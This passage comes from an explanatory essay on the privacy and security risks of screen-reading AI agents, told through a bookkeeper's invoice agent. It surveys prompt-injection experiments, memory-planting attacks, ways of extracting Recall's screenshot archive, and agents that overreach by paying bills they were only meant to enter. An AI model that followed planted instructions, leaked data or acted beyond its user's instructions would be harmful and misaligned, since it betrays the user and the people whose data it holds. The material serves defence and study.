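The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered a better explanation in a 2004 article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, and later in a book. In her account, each social setting has norms about how information should move, and moving information in a way that breaks those norms breaches privacy. If a patient tells a doctor about heavy drinking, the doctor may properly tell a specialist, but telling the patient's employer would breach the patient's privacy.

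Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its subject (the person it is about), its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared (the "transmission principle"). For Priya's message, the subject and sender are Priya, the recipient is the bookkeeper, the information is about health, and the terms are confidentiality between colleagues. Without Priya's knowledge, the screen capture adds the agent's provider as a recipient and replaces her terms with the provider's.

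Sharing the invoice is easier to justify under the same test. The supplier sent it to be recorded and paid, and companies routinely pass invoices to outside accountants and software firms for that purpose. Sending it to a model that enters the bill fits those terms fairly well. Using it to train a model for other customers fits less well, because that has nothing to do with paying the supplier. A single screenshot can therefore contain both a proper flow and a breach, and the proper flow can become a breach at a later step.

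The agent's provider gets an extra copy of Priya's message that neither she nor the invoice work needs. Her mail or messaging company may already process the message by machine, but it does so to deliver it to the person she chose. The extra copy can harm Priya even if no one at the provider reads it. Suppose the agent remembers the message and a week later drafts an email to the office manager: "Priya is in hospital, so I have moved the supplier review." Once sent, that email would reveal her hospital stay to the people she wanted to keep it from.

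Norms change, and people may come to expect screen recording if everyone's screen is recorded. But Nissenbaum argues that a new practice must also serve the purposes of its setting at least as well as the old one did. An agent that enters bills might pass that test, but a record of a colleague's illness in an invoice routine serves no purpose in that setting.

The screen may also show information about bystanders other than Priya, such as a self-employed plumber whose invoice lists a home address and a personal bank account. None of these people can see the agent's settings, and the bookkeeper controls whether the data is used for training. Their information is exposed even though everyone means well, unlike when someone installs screen recording to watch another person in secret.

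### Windows Recall from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft tried constant observation on a large scale before the current agents arrived. In May 2024 it announced Recall, a feature for a new class of Windows laptops called Copilot+ PCs. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and builds a searchable timeline, so a user can find, for example, a spreadsheet that was open on Tuesday. Microsoft's main assurance was that the images never left the computer.

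Researchers soon found that this assurance offered limited protection. The database was unencrypted, and any program on the machine could read it without special permission, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. Alexander Hagenah, a researcher in Zurich, published a tool called TotalRecall that extracted its contents. In a test, another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, used ordinary data-stealing malware to extract Recall's data before Microsoft's antivirus software reacted.

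Microsoft delayed Recall's launch twice and rebuilt the feature. It is now off unless the user turns it on and confirms the choice, and opening it requires a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. The archive is encrypted in isolated storage, and a filter is meant to skip passwords, card numbers and similar data. Microsoft released this version to all owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025.

Some software makers decided not to rely on the filter. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began using a Windows setting made for copy-protected films, which makes its window appear blank in screenshots. Signal complained that Microsoft had given apps no proper way to opt out of Recall, and warned that the workaround could interfere with screen readers and magnifiers. The setting would also hide Signal's window from an agent that works from screenshots. That summer the browser Brave told Windows to treat all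 its tabs as private, which stops Recall but still allows ordinary screenshots.

Hagenah's new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, gets the data without breaking the encryption. It waits until the user has unlocked Recall, then injects itself into the process that displays the decrypted images and copies them along with the extracted text. It runs from an ordinary account without administrator rights. Hagenah reported the method to Microsoft in March 2026 and published the tool in April, after Microsoft had closed the case. Beaumont confirmed that it worked and set off no security alerts.

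Microsoft does not regard this as a vulnerability. According to The BL:UF, it says the access is consistent with the intended protections, because a program that runs under the logged-in user's account has that user's trust. This is a fair description of how Windows works, since such a program could take its own screenshots anyway. But those screenshots would only show what appeared after the malware arrived. If Recall has been running, the malware can also take months of earlier screenshots, including messages that both sides have since deleted. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the archive has to be readable whenever its owner is using it.

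Few people are exposed so far, because fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall, according to GeekWire reporting cited by The BL:UF. The University of Pennsylvania's information security office told its administrators to disable Recall. Companies that retire a laptop also have to deal with its Recall archive, because a standard certificate of data destruction doesn't currently prove that anyone wiped the database.

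In November the German site FinanzNachrichten carried a report, *Windows 11* (2026), that Microsoft plans to extend Recall after making some changes. Microsoft also appears to be working on a more modest alternative. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) describes "Project Pantheon", in which users save items by hand and search them through a chat window, with no launch date yet. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* calls what is apparently the same feature Context Vault and expresses doubt that it will win over sceptics.

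Recall collects everything and keeps it on the computer, while Pantheon collects only what the user picks but is a cloud service. Pantheon is probably still safer for Priya, because the bookkeeper has no reason to save the message.

### Screenpipe's local archive

The program Screenpipe takes Recall's approach further. It records the screen and, if the user wants, audio from the microphone. It extracts the text and stores everything in a database on the user's computer, where other programs can search it. If the bookkeeper also ran a model on her computer, she could ask when she last dealt with a supplier without sending anything to an outside company. Screenpipe's developers publish its source code, so specialists can check where the data goes, which they can't easily do with Recall.

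The privacy of this arrangement depends on what she connects to it. If she lets a cloud model search the archive, the model's provider receives whatever text the search returns, even though the archive itself stays local. A question about Tuesday's invoices could bring back the 11:42 capture with Priya's banner still in it.

### Testing local processing and automatic redaction

The case for these two measures is serious. If software masks sensitive items before it saves an image, and a model on the laptop interprets the images, they never leave the laptop, so no provider can retain them or train on them. The bookkeeper doesn't have to trust anyone's deletion policy. A thief might still target the archive, but the sensitive items in it would be masked.

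The first difficulty is that her agent's model runs on the provider's servers, and after six o'clock the screen it works on is in a data centre too. Her own computer could store a daytime archive or run a small model that drafts the routine, but the provider must be able to read the accounting site for the nightly run. As with Recall, anyone who gained access to her account on the computer could also read the local archive.

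Redaction has a mixed record. The BL:UF summarises a test of Recall's filter that The Register ran on a Copilot+ laptop in August 2025. The filter left out the card fields on Microsoft's own shopping site and a bank's routing and account numbers, but it captured the same bank's homepage, balance and deposit screens. This was one journalist's test of one version, so it doesn't give an error rate. The pattern is still plausible, because a card number has a recognisable format that makes it easier to detect than a balance.

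Even a good filter would miss many private images at this volume. Suppose 1% of a day's captures, or about 58 images, contain something private, and the filter catches 95% of them. It would still miss about three a day, or more than 600 in a working year. Some people would also be affected much more than others. A filter that doesn't recognise one bank's balance page will probably miss it every time, so it would give hardly any protection to some people's data even if it worked well for most.

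TokenFeed's *OpenAI explains how it learns from you while forgetting you* describes Privacy Filter, a tool OpenAI uses before training to find and mask personal information in text, including the conversations of users who have left the training setting on. OpenAI reports that the tool beat every comparable one in its own evaluations. In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, OpenAI is more cautious, promising to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". Removing Priya's name would help a good deal against a stranger reading the training data, but much less against a colleague, who could guess who is in hospital on Thursday.

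Redaction can also remove information the job needs. Filters like the one in Atlas are meant to keep out bank account numbers, but the bookkeeper's agent has to read them to notice when a supplier's have changed. A filter that sorts information by type can't determine that the account number belongs in the invoice work and a colleague's doctor's appointment doesn't. As Nissenbaum argues, that depends on who sent the information, to whom and on what terms.

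An agent might make that judgement itself. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can, using situations built from norms of the kind Nissenbaum describes. The researchers gave a model a simulated record of work with tools such as email and a calendar, asked it to carry out the last step, such as sending a message, and checked whether the message revealed anything it should have kept back. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even with instructions to protect privacy. The models did better when the researchers just asked them whether sharing the information would be acceptable.

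Both models are now very old, so their leak rates are weak evidence of how a current dot would behave. The gap between judging and acting is still worth testing for, because a provider could easily measure an agent's judgment and report the result as its behavior. Local storage and encryption would not have prevented these leaks, since the agent sent the information out itself while working.

Redaction works best where software can identify exactly which item is secret and the model never has to process it. Passwords are the clearest case. Xcelcor reports that, according to OpenAI, the AI model doesn't receive the password when a dot signs in through the password manager 1Password. The password manager fills in the field, so there is nothing to mask afterwards. No similar arrangement exists for a colleague's message, which can appear anywhere and contain anything.

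For the invoice agent, collecting less data is more dependable than cleaning it up afterwards. The bookkeeper can make the recording in a separate account on her laptop, with only the mailbox and the accounting site open and no messaging app that could show a banner. She can use an old invoice and stop after ten minutes. This keeps Priya's message out of the recording. The agent could still see it at night if Priya writes to the shared mailbox, because it has to open messages there to identify invoices. Forwarding only the invoice attachments to the agent, as in the connector arrangement, would prevent it from seeing most such messages.

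## When what the agent reads gives it instructions

Forwarding only the attachments keeps most private messages away from the agent, but someone outside the company still wrote each attachment. Suppose one PDF contains an instruction below the total, addressed to any AI system that opens the file, to do something unrelated to the invoice. The bookkeeper would ignore the instruction or phone the supplier to ask why it was there, but the agent may follow it, in which case the prompt injection has worked.

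This can happen because the model receives the maker's rules, the bookkeeper's request and the screen capture as one long sequence. The software can label the capture as material to read, and makers train their models to treat it that way. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and nothing beyond that training enforces them. Databases have a similar weakness, which programmers avoid by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from data inside a language model.

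Working from a screen makes the problem harder. Chen and colleagues call software environments "mixed-trust by default", because what the agent observes can combine the user's intent, ordinary interface text and an attacker's words. In a screenshot all of these are pixels, and an attacker's fake warning can look the same as a real one from the accounting site. The agent also can't ignore everything that reads like an instruction. To do its job, it has to follow "Enter the date as DD/MM/YYYY" beside a form field and "Payment due within 30 days" on an invoice.

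### Phishing, malware and harmful requests

Prompt injection exploits the model rather than a person, so it can succeed with text that wouldn't fool the bookkeeper. Phishing has to deceive her, for example with an email that persuades her to type her password into a false site.

The fraudster's invoice with a false account number falls somewhere between the two, because it gives the agent a false fact without changing its task, whereas an injection changes the task. The distinction is less clear when a letter says that a supplier has moved banks and asks the reader to update the records. The agent is a confused deputy in either case. The distinction still matters because some defences stop planted instructions but not planted facts.

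Malware is code that runs on the victim's computer. Security software can search for known malware, and a software maker can often fix the flaw it exploits with an update. An injection, by contrast, may be only a few sentences in plain English. The agent's legitimate software carries out its instructions, using permissions the user granted.

A user can also ask for something harmful. If the bookkeeper tells the agent to forge invoices, the agent has to decide whether to refuse the person it is supposed to obey. A model can be good at resisting injections and poor at refusing such requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every injection test, but that it refused malicious requests in coding and computer-use work at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared.

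### Where an attacker can place the text

An attacker can get text in front of an agent through ordinary channels. Anyone can email the shared mailbox. A document may contain an attacker's text even when a trusted colleague forwards it. Attackers can also put text on web pages they don't control, because many sites display comments, reviews or listings written by strangers. They can show a pop-up on a site by buying an advertising slot.

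The text doesn't have to be hidden, either. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) argue in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* that it hardly matters whether a person could spot the attack if the agent works with little or no supervision. The bookkeeper would be suspicious of a crude message in large type, but wouldn't see it while the agent was working alone at two in the morning.

The invoice agent is most exposed through email and documents because it opens both every night. It opens web pages less often, mainly when a supplier sends a download link instead of an attachment.

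### Experiments on the agents of 2024 and 2025

Zhang and colleagues inserted pop-ups into two standard collections of computer tasks, OSWorld for the desktop and VisualWebArena for websites. They tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on tasks chosen for being easy. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. The researchers had not linked the pop-ups to anything, but the agents wasted so many steps clicking them that their task completion rate fell by 47%.

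The 86% is a share of steps, not of tasks, and it assumes that the attacker knows the user's request and can word the pop-up to match it. When the attacker had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the rate fell from 93% to 54% for GPT-4-Turbo working from desktop screenshots, and from 62% to 8% for GPT-4o on websites. These lower rates are less reassuring for the bookkeeper than for most users, because an attacker who sends a document to an invoices mailbox can easily guess what the agent reading it has been asked to do.

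In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would follow planted instructions far enough to cause real damage. They connected a Linux desktop in a virtual machine to copies of a file-sharing site, a forum and a chat service, and let the attacker write only where ordinary users could. They combined nine everyday requests, such as installing a program from instructions found online, with 24 harmful goals and four variations in wording to make 864 tests. Each test began on the page with the planted text. A script checked whether the harm had happened, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

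The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 42.9% of these tests, and OpenAI's Operator failed 7.6%. Much of the difference came from Operator's checks, which asked the user to confirm important actions or warned of a suspected injection. When the researchers let Operator continue past every check, as an inattentive user might, it failed 30.9%.

The third experiment, *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), used 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service, with the malicious text visible on the page. Anthropic's computer-use agents carried out the planted task in up to 51% of cases on a single platform, and agents confined to a browser did so in up to 100%. The two groups faced different cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much Anthropic's built-in defences help, although the researchers partly credit those defences for it. The two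 Anthropic agents did badly on email, completing the attacker's task in 45% and 37% of cases and recognising fewer than 16% of the cases as attacks.

When Cao and colleagues asked an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro to reply to emails, it attempted the planted task in 97% of cases, compared with 17% when they asked it only to summarise them. They concluded that an agent is more likely to follow an instruction that resembles its work. For the invoice agent, a planted request to change a supplier's record is therefore more dangerous than one to delete system files, because changing supplier records looks like bookkeeping.

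Liao and colleagues also tested newer models on 50 of their tasks, this time making each agent navigate on its own from the start. They chose the tasks on which attacks had worked best, so the rates overstate the typical risk, but the rates do show how the agents changed.

| Agent | Never reached the planted text | Tried the attacker's task but failed | Recognised the attack | Carried out the attack |
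|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 30 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 |

In the remaining runs the agent ignored the text or stopped early. Sonnet 3.7 often avoided the attack because it got lost before reaching the malicious text. Opus 4.5 rarely got lost and could complete the attacker's task, so its greater skill made it less safe. Opus 4.6 was just as skilled but detected half of the attacks.

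### Results for the models of 2026

The success rates of these attacks have fallen a great deal since Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026. Most of the figures come from system cards, the documents in which makers report their tests of a new model. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February card, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of a later card, gives the same figure for Opus 4.6 on computer use and about 0.4% for a newer model, Mythos Preview.

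Opus 5 followed in July, and Anthropic found that its agent safety had improved most in resisting injection, including during computer use. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5, from September, did about as well or better on all the injection tests, but Anthropic warns that in some cases it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

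The improvement hasn't been steady from one model to the next. Mythos 5 set a record on Gray Swan's test when it came out, but Anthropic placed it between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on computer-use safety tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes the model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injections and criticises Anthropic for reporting the decline quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Users therefore can't assume that moving an agent to a newer model makes it safer against injections.

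TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, in which the instruction arrives in an email, file, web page or other material that the agent handles. That is about 75 times the direct rate, and an attack would reach the invoice agent by this indirect route. The figures are only a rough guide to Dots, which launched on a later model, GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic also notes that the percentages count successful attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the chance of a breach at a customer.

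Collections of known attacks go out of date once developers train agents against them, so researchers keep creating new ones. *MetaPI* (2026) builds injection tests from existing agent benchmarks, and *INFUSE* (2026) covers indirect injection across different attack surfaces in one benchmark.

### What repetition does to a small risk

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with every hostile document a nightly agent reads, just as the chance of the agent making an error grows over thirty invoices. If the encounters are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

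Only hostile documents count as attempts, and most invoices contain no attack. If the shared mailbox receives one hostile document a week, it will take almost two years to receive 100. Over that period, the chance of at least one successful attack would be about 33% if each hostile document had a 0.4% chance of success, and about 10% if each had a 0.1% chance.

The calculation overstates the risk when attacks are alike. Suppose 1% of attack wordings always work on a certain model and the other 99% never do. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen wording a hundred times still has only a 1% chance of success, because if the first attempt fails, the other 99 will too. Anthropic's February results partly show this effect. At 17.8% per attempt, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% after eight independent attempts. According to VentureBeat, the measured rate reached 78.6% only by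 the 200th attempt, so some test situations must have been much harder to attack than others.

Attack attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who sees how the agent responds can change the wording to make the next attempt more likely to work. And because thousands of customers use the same model, wording that works on one company's agent will probably work on many others. A single bookkeeper's risk may be small in most months, but the provider could face a great many breaches in the same week.

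### Three conditions for data theft

In 2025, Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described three conditions an injection needs to steal data, which he called the "lethal trifecta". The agent must have access to private data, it must read untrusted content, which can carry the attacker's instructions, and it must have some way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

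The invoice agent meets all three whether it controls the whole desktop or the bookkeeper limits it to mail and accounting. It can read the company's accounts, mail and suppliers' bank details. It opens messages that anyone can send. It can also write emails, which can easily carry data out of the company. Blocking outgoing mail wouldn't be enough if the agent can still open links, because a web address can contain data, which the site's owner receives when the agent visits. The morning summary could also leak data if it can display images from outside sites.

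The experiments by Liao and colleagues show how much the third condition matters. On the file-sharing site and the forum, no agent in the main test stole data, although several tried in about half of the tests or more. On the chat service, where sending messages is normal, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 27% of the theft tests and GPT-4o in 30%. The researchers attribute the difference partly to how hard the steps were on the first two sites. Those sites had no barrier that would stop a more capable agent, so one could well succeed there.

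The connector that can only enter bills removes one of Willison's conditions, a way to send data out. The agent still reads untrusted invoices and can see some private records, but it can't write an email or open a web page, as long as it has no browser on the cloud machine. Willison's conditions only cover data theft, though. A fraudulent payment requires only untrusted content and an agent with the authority to pay, not private data or a separate way to send it out.

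### Instructions that stay in memory

An injected instruction normally works only while it stays in the model's input. If an agent reads one in an invoice, the instruction is gone when the agent starts a new task the next night. But an agent with memory may store the instruction and retrieve it later.

Suppose an attacker emails an invoice containing a sentence that reads like a standing preference, for example that all statements should also go to a certain outside address. On Monday night, the agent saves this as a fact about the company's practices. The bookkeeper deletes the suspicious email on Tuesday, but the memory remains. On Friday, the software adds the stored memories to the model's input along with her request. The sentence now appears among the agent's saved facts about its user, which the model has good reason to treat as reliable, and no longer looks like part of a stranger's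 invoice.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated such an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in 2024. A hostile web page planted a memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to a server Rehberger controlled. OpenAI closed the data's route out of the app. This removed Willison's third condition, but attackers could still plant memories.

An attacker who plants an instruction in the agent's memory has to succeed only once, because the instruction then returns every night without another hostile document. A learned routine carries the same risk if the agent can revise it without asking, since a step added one night would become part of the job. The bookkeeper can read the routine before she saves it, but this protects her only if later changes also need her consent. It would be safer to stop the agent from saving anything to memory while it works through outside documents,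 but then it would no longer learn, for instance, that one supplier always puts the due date on the second page.

### Warnings, training and content classifiers

The easiest defence to add is a standing instruction to ignore suspicious content, but it hardly works. Cao and colleagues added one to several agents and found that it lowered the attack success rate in some combinations of model and platform and raised it in others. On the 50 high-risk tasks used by Liao and colleagues, attacks still succeeded against two agents about half the time. This isn't surprising, because the warning is more text in the same sequence as the attacker's, and the model may follow either.

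Makers can also train the model itself to resist these attacks, by exposing it to many of them and rewarding it for keeping to the user's task. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play and rewarded for finding successful attacks, according to TechRepublic. The fall from 17.8% to about 0.4% between two of Anthropic's models is good evidence that training can reduce the risk, since the figures are for the models themselves. But training doesn't always carry over to new settings. When Liao and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to put trusted instructions above untrusted data, it still followed the malicious instruction in about half of the high-risk tasks. A low rate also applies only to the attacks in the test. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

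A content classifier is a separate program that checks material for signs of an injection before the agent acts on it, while an action reviewer checks what the agent is about to do. A classifier can help a model that is already fairly resistant, and the maker can update it without retraining the model. In Anthropic's February tests, safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. The best classifier that Liao and colleagues tried detected only 30% of the injections.

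A stricter classifier would also stop more genuine invoices, because they too contain requests, such as to pay by a certain date, quote a reference or sometimes note a new address. At thirty invoices a night and 220 nights a year, a classifier that wrongly stopped 1% of them would hold back 66 genuine invoices a year, which the bookkeeper could manage. At 10%, she would have 660 to release by hand, and she would probably start releasing them without checking.

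### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

Training and classifiers are meant to make mistakes less likely. Another approach assumes that a model may be misled by what it reads and limits what can happen as a result. Willison proposed an early version in 2023, in which one model plans without seeing untrusted content and another reads that content but can't choose actions. CaMeL, a later system, builds on this idea for agents that call named functions such as "send email".

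Applying it to a screen looked impossible, because a computer-use agent normally decides each click by looking at the result of the last one. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found a way around this. Their agent would enter an invoice roughly as follows:

1. The planning model receives only the bookkeeper's request. Before anything opens, it writes a complete program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie notice, a login page or a supplier who isn't on the list.
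2. As the program runs, a second model looks at the screen and answers the program's questions. It might report where the "Amount" field is or what total the invoice shows.
3. Another model call compares the answer with an expected condition, for example that the new-bill form is open, and returns yes or no.
4. Ordinary software follows the branch that the planner wrote for that answer, and clicks or types.

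A planted instruction may completely corrupt the second model's answers, but answering questions is all that model can do. If the plan has no step for emailing the accounts to a stranger, the agent can't email them. Foerster and colleagues call this control flow integrity, meaning that untrusted content can't add, remove or reorder the steps. Unlike a low attack success rate in a test, this protection doesn't depend on how clever the attacker's wording is.

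The design also makes the agent much less capable. Without it, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the OSWorld tasks that a script could check. With it, the agent solved 62 of those 109 (57%) when it could try five different plans, and 31 (28%) when it had only one. The lower figure is more relevant to overnight work, because the higher one assumes that somebody can pick out the plan that worked. An agent that tries five plans on a live accounting site may also enter the same bill five times. These results come from older models, and the researchers found that success depended mostly on the quality of the planner, so a current model would probably do better.

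An attacker who can't add a step to the plan may still be able to influence which of its existing branches the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They placed a false cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the false one and landed on a site of the attacker's choosing. The researchers then added two kinds of check, one comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and the other using a second model to confirm what the first had found. Both stopped some attacks, but neither was reliable. In one variation, tiny changes to an advertisement's pixels misled the model that read the screen, and the result still passed the checks. The researchers expect attacks to be harder when a plan is specific to one task, such as a transfer of funds, because the attacker has to mislead the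 model at several points in the right order.

Invoice entry suits this design better than most office work because the steps hardly vary from night to night. The bookkeeper could read and approve the plan once, and anything the plan didn't cover, such as a request to split a bill between two departments, would wait until morning. A learned routine doesn't provide this protection by itself, because the model still chooses each click after reading the screen.

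A fixed plan also works better with a connector than with a mouse. A rule such as "never pay an account that isn't on the supplier list" is easy to enforce on a function called "pay supplier" but hard to enforce on a click, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. With a fixed plan and a connector that can only enter bills, a planted instruction could change very little. But the agent would still enter a false amount from an invoice, because the plan tells it to enter whatever amount the invoice shows.

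## When the agent does something the user did not intend

A fixed plan keeps strangers from adding steps to the invoice work, but the planned steps may be wrong. For example, the bookkeeper might find that the agent has paid £90 to a firm she has never heard of. The invoice is genuine, and nobody has tried to trick the agent.

The agent may have learned the wrong rule, to pay every invoice, because the user paid every one it watched her handle. Or it may have learned the right rule, to pay any firm on the company's supplier list, but a colleague later began adding firms just to store their quotes. Or the routine may have been only to enter bills, and the agent paid this one because the word "overdue" appeared at the top. That would be overreach, an action beyond what the user asked or allowed, with no attacker involved.

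She can usually find the cause by reading the routine. If following it would have been a mistake even on the day she recorded it, the routine was wrong from the start. If it was right then but is wrong now, it is out of date. If it doesn't mention paying, the agent overreached. Rewriting the routine helps in the first two cases, but it may not stop an agent from going beyond its routine.

### Five invoices and the rules that fit them

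Programming by demonstration means creating a program by showing a computer how to do a task instead of writing instructions. Researchers have tried it since the 1970s. A macro recorder only stores the steps, but a system that is shown how to process one invoice must work out how to process the next, which will have a different supplier, date and amount. This is difficult mainly because the same recorded steps fit many rules.

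Suppose the bookkeeper records herself paying five invoices, for £48, £85, £120, £310 and £440, as soon as she sees them. All are from suppliers the company already uses. Her actions fit "pay every invoice", "pay known suppliers" and "pay amounts under £500", as well as many rules that nobody would think of. If the invoices share ten features, such as a PDF attachment, a price in pounds and arrival on a weekday, any combination of those features could be her condition for paying, which makes 2^10, or 1,024, possible rules. Five more invoices with the same ten features wouldn't rule out any of them.

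An extra demonstration is useful when the rules give different results for it. Two invoices are enough to distinguish the three plausible rules and a fourth that combines two of them.

| Rule | £1,240 from a known supplier | £90 from a new supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every invoice | Pay | Pay |
| Pay known suppliers | Pay | Hold |
| Pay amounts under £500 | Hold | Pay |
| Pay known suppliers if the amount is under £500 | Hold | Hold |

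If she pays the £1,240 invoice and sets the £90 one aside, only "pay known suppliers" fits both choices. But she may not think to record the second case, because someone showing how she pays invoices will naturally choose ones she pays. The recording then contains no example of her declining to pay.

Demonstrations are also a slow way to find an exact limit. If she pays a £440 invoice on sight but holds one for £1,240, the highest whole-pound amount she would pay without checking could be any of 800 figures. Finding it by halving the range each time would take up to ten more invoices of just the right size. The agent could instead ask her whether she checks invoices above a certain amount. Asking can also reveal her reason, which a demonstration can't. She may have paid the £440 on sight only because she had spoken to the supplier that morning. Her answer may also be wrong, since people often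 describe the procedure they are supposed to follow instead of what they actually do.

Allen Cypher's Eager, a 1991 program for Apple's HyperCard, detected repeated patterns and highlighted in green the item it predicted the user would click next. The user could check several predictions against her intentions before letting Eager finish the job. Tessa Lau and colleagues later built a text editor, SMARTedit, that kept track of all the programs consistent with the user's examples and discarded those that a new example contradicted. An invoice agent could use the same idea by paying a bill only when every remaining rule results in payment. After the five recordings, it would pay small bills from known suppliers and leave everything else until the morning.

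Today's agents need far fewer examples than those systems, because a language model has enough general knowledge of bookkeeping to dismiss a rule about weekdays. However, it fills the remaining gaps with whatever is usual, and that general knowledge doesn't include this company's habit of holding one builder's bills until somebody has inspected the work. The guess can also be hard to spot in the draft routine. If the draft contains the line "Open the payment screen and pay the invoice", with no condition attached, the agent has guessed that it should pay every invoice.

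Some developers avoid having agents learn from recordings for this reason. In the 2025 announcement *Launch HN*, mahmoud-almadi, a founder of the start-up Cyberdesk, argues that written instructions capture far more than a recording of a few runs can. Cyberdesk sells agents that learn from written instructions, so the founder has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the five invoices support the point.

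### When circumstances change

Even if the bookkeeper teaches the agent the right rule, it may still make wrong payments in March. For example, a supplier might send faulty goods and agree with the owner that the company will withhold payment. A new auditor might want two people to approve any payment above £1,000. Or a supplier might start sending monthly statements from the same address as its invoices, listing bills the company has already paid. The routine stays the same in each case, and nothing on the screen indicates that the agent should stop.

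The agent's own work can also weaken a rule. For example, the rule "pay known suppliers" protects the company as long as the bookkeeper has checked every firm on the list. If the agent can add a supplier whenever an invoice arrives from a new one, every firm becomes a known supplier by its second invoice. The rule then no longer prevents payments to unchecked firms, even though its wording hasn't changed.

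Chen and colleagues recommend distinguishing where a failure becomes visible from where its cause arose. They treat maintenance as its own stage, in which interfaces, tools and working habits drift away from what the agent learned. The distinction is useful here because a wrong payment at two in the morning looks like the model's mistake, but even a better model would make the same payment if nobody had told it about the faulty goods. Someone has to check periodically that the routine still matches current working practice, and an expiry date on the routine would at least prompt that check.

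### Replaying clicks and reading the screen

Changes to the software itself are easier to notice, but the result depends on how the agent repeats its work. Suppose the accounting site replaces its "Save" button with two buttons, putting "Save and schedule payment" in the old position and "Save draft" beside it.

An agent that replays recorded clicks exactly will schedule a payment for every bill it enters. This misfire may continue for weeks because each step appears to succeed. If the site had instead moved the form to another page, the clicks would have landed on empty space and the routine would have broken. That would have been annoying, but the bookkeeper would have found thirty unentered invoices in the morning and known that something was wrong.

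A model that reads the screen before each click would probably choose "Save draft", since the job is to enter bills. It also handles a moved form, and the cookie notices and update messages that stop a replay. But it has to improvise, and its choice depends on how it interprets the purpose of the work. If the routine begins "This makes sure our suppliers are paid on time", the model could reasonably schedule the payment instead. The user may never learn that it had to choose, because the work is finished either way.

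Cyberdesk combines the two methods. According to mahmoud-almadi, its agent stores a screenshot with each recorded action and compares it with the live screen before repeating the action. If nothing important has changed, the agent replays the step. Otherwise, it hands the rest of the task to a computer-use model, along with a record of the steps taken so far. Most runs therefore stay cheap and predictable.

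The weak point is deciding what counts as different. Another founder in the field said in the same discussion that somebody still has to determine how strictly the agent should follow its recording. For invoices, the size of a visual change is a poor guide to its importance. A supplier's new account number may change only eight small digits, while a harmless new colour scheme changes much more of the screen. A comparison meant to catch moved buttons could easily miss the new number. The agent should compare the account number with the one on file, as text, even when the page looks familiar.

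### Between the check and the click

An agent can check the right thing and still act wrongly if the situation changes before it acts. Suppose an agent opens a bill at 2:10 and sees that it is unpaid. The company's owner pays it from a phone at 2:12. The agent then submits its own payment at 2:14, and the supplier receives the money twice.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. It is a well-known problem in operating systems, where a program may check that it can safely write to a file and then open a different file that someone has put in its place. Chen and colleagues point out that agents working by mouse and keyboard are prone to it because of the delay between capturing the screen and clicking.

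The agent can shorten the gap between checking a bill and paying it by checking again just before it pays. Finishing one bill before opening the next also helps, because an agent that checks all thirty bills before paying any may rely on information that is an hour old. Neither habit closes the gap completely. A connector can close it if its payment function checks and pays the bill in a single operation, so that the accounting software rejects a second payment. Some websites make the same check when they receive the click, but the agent can't tell from the screen whether a particular site does.

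### Agents that carry on regardless

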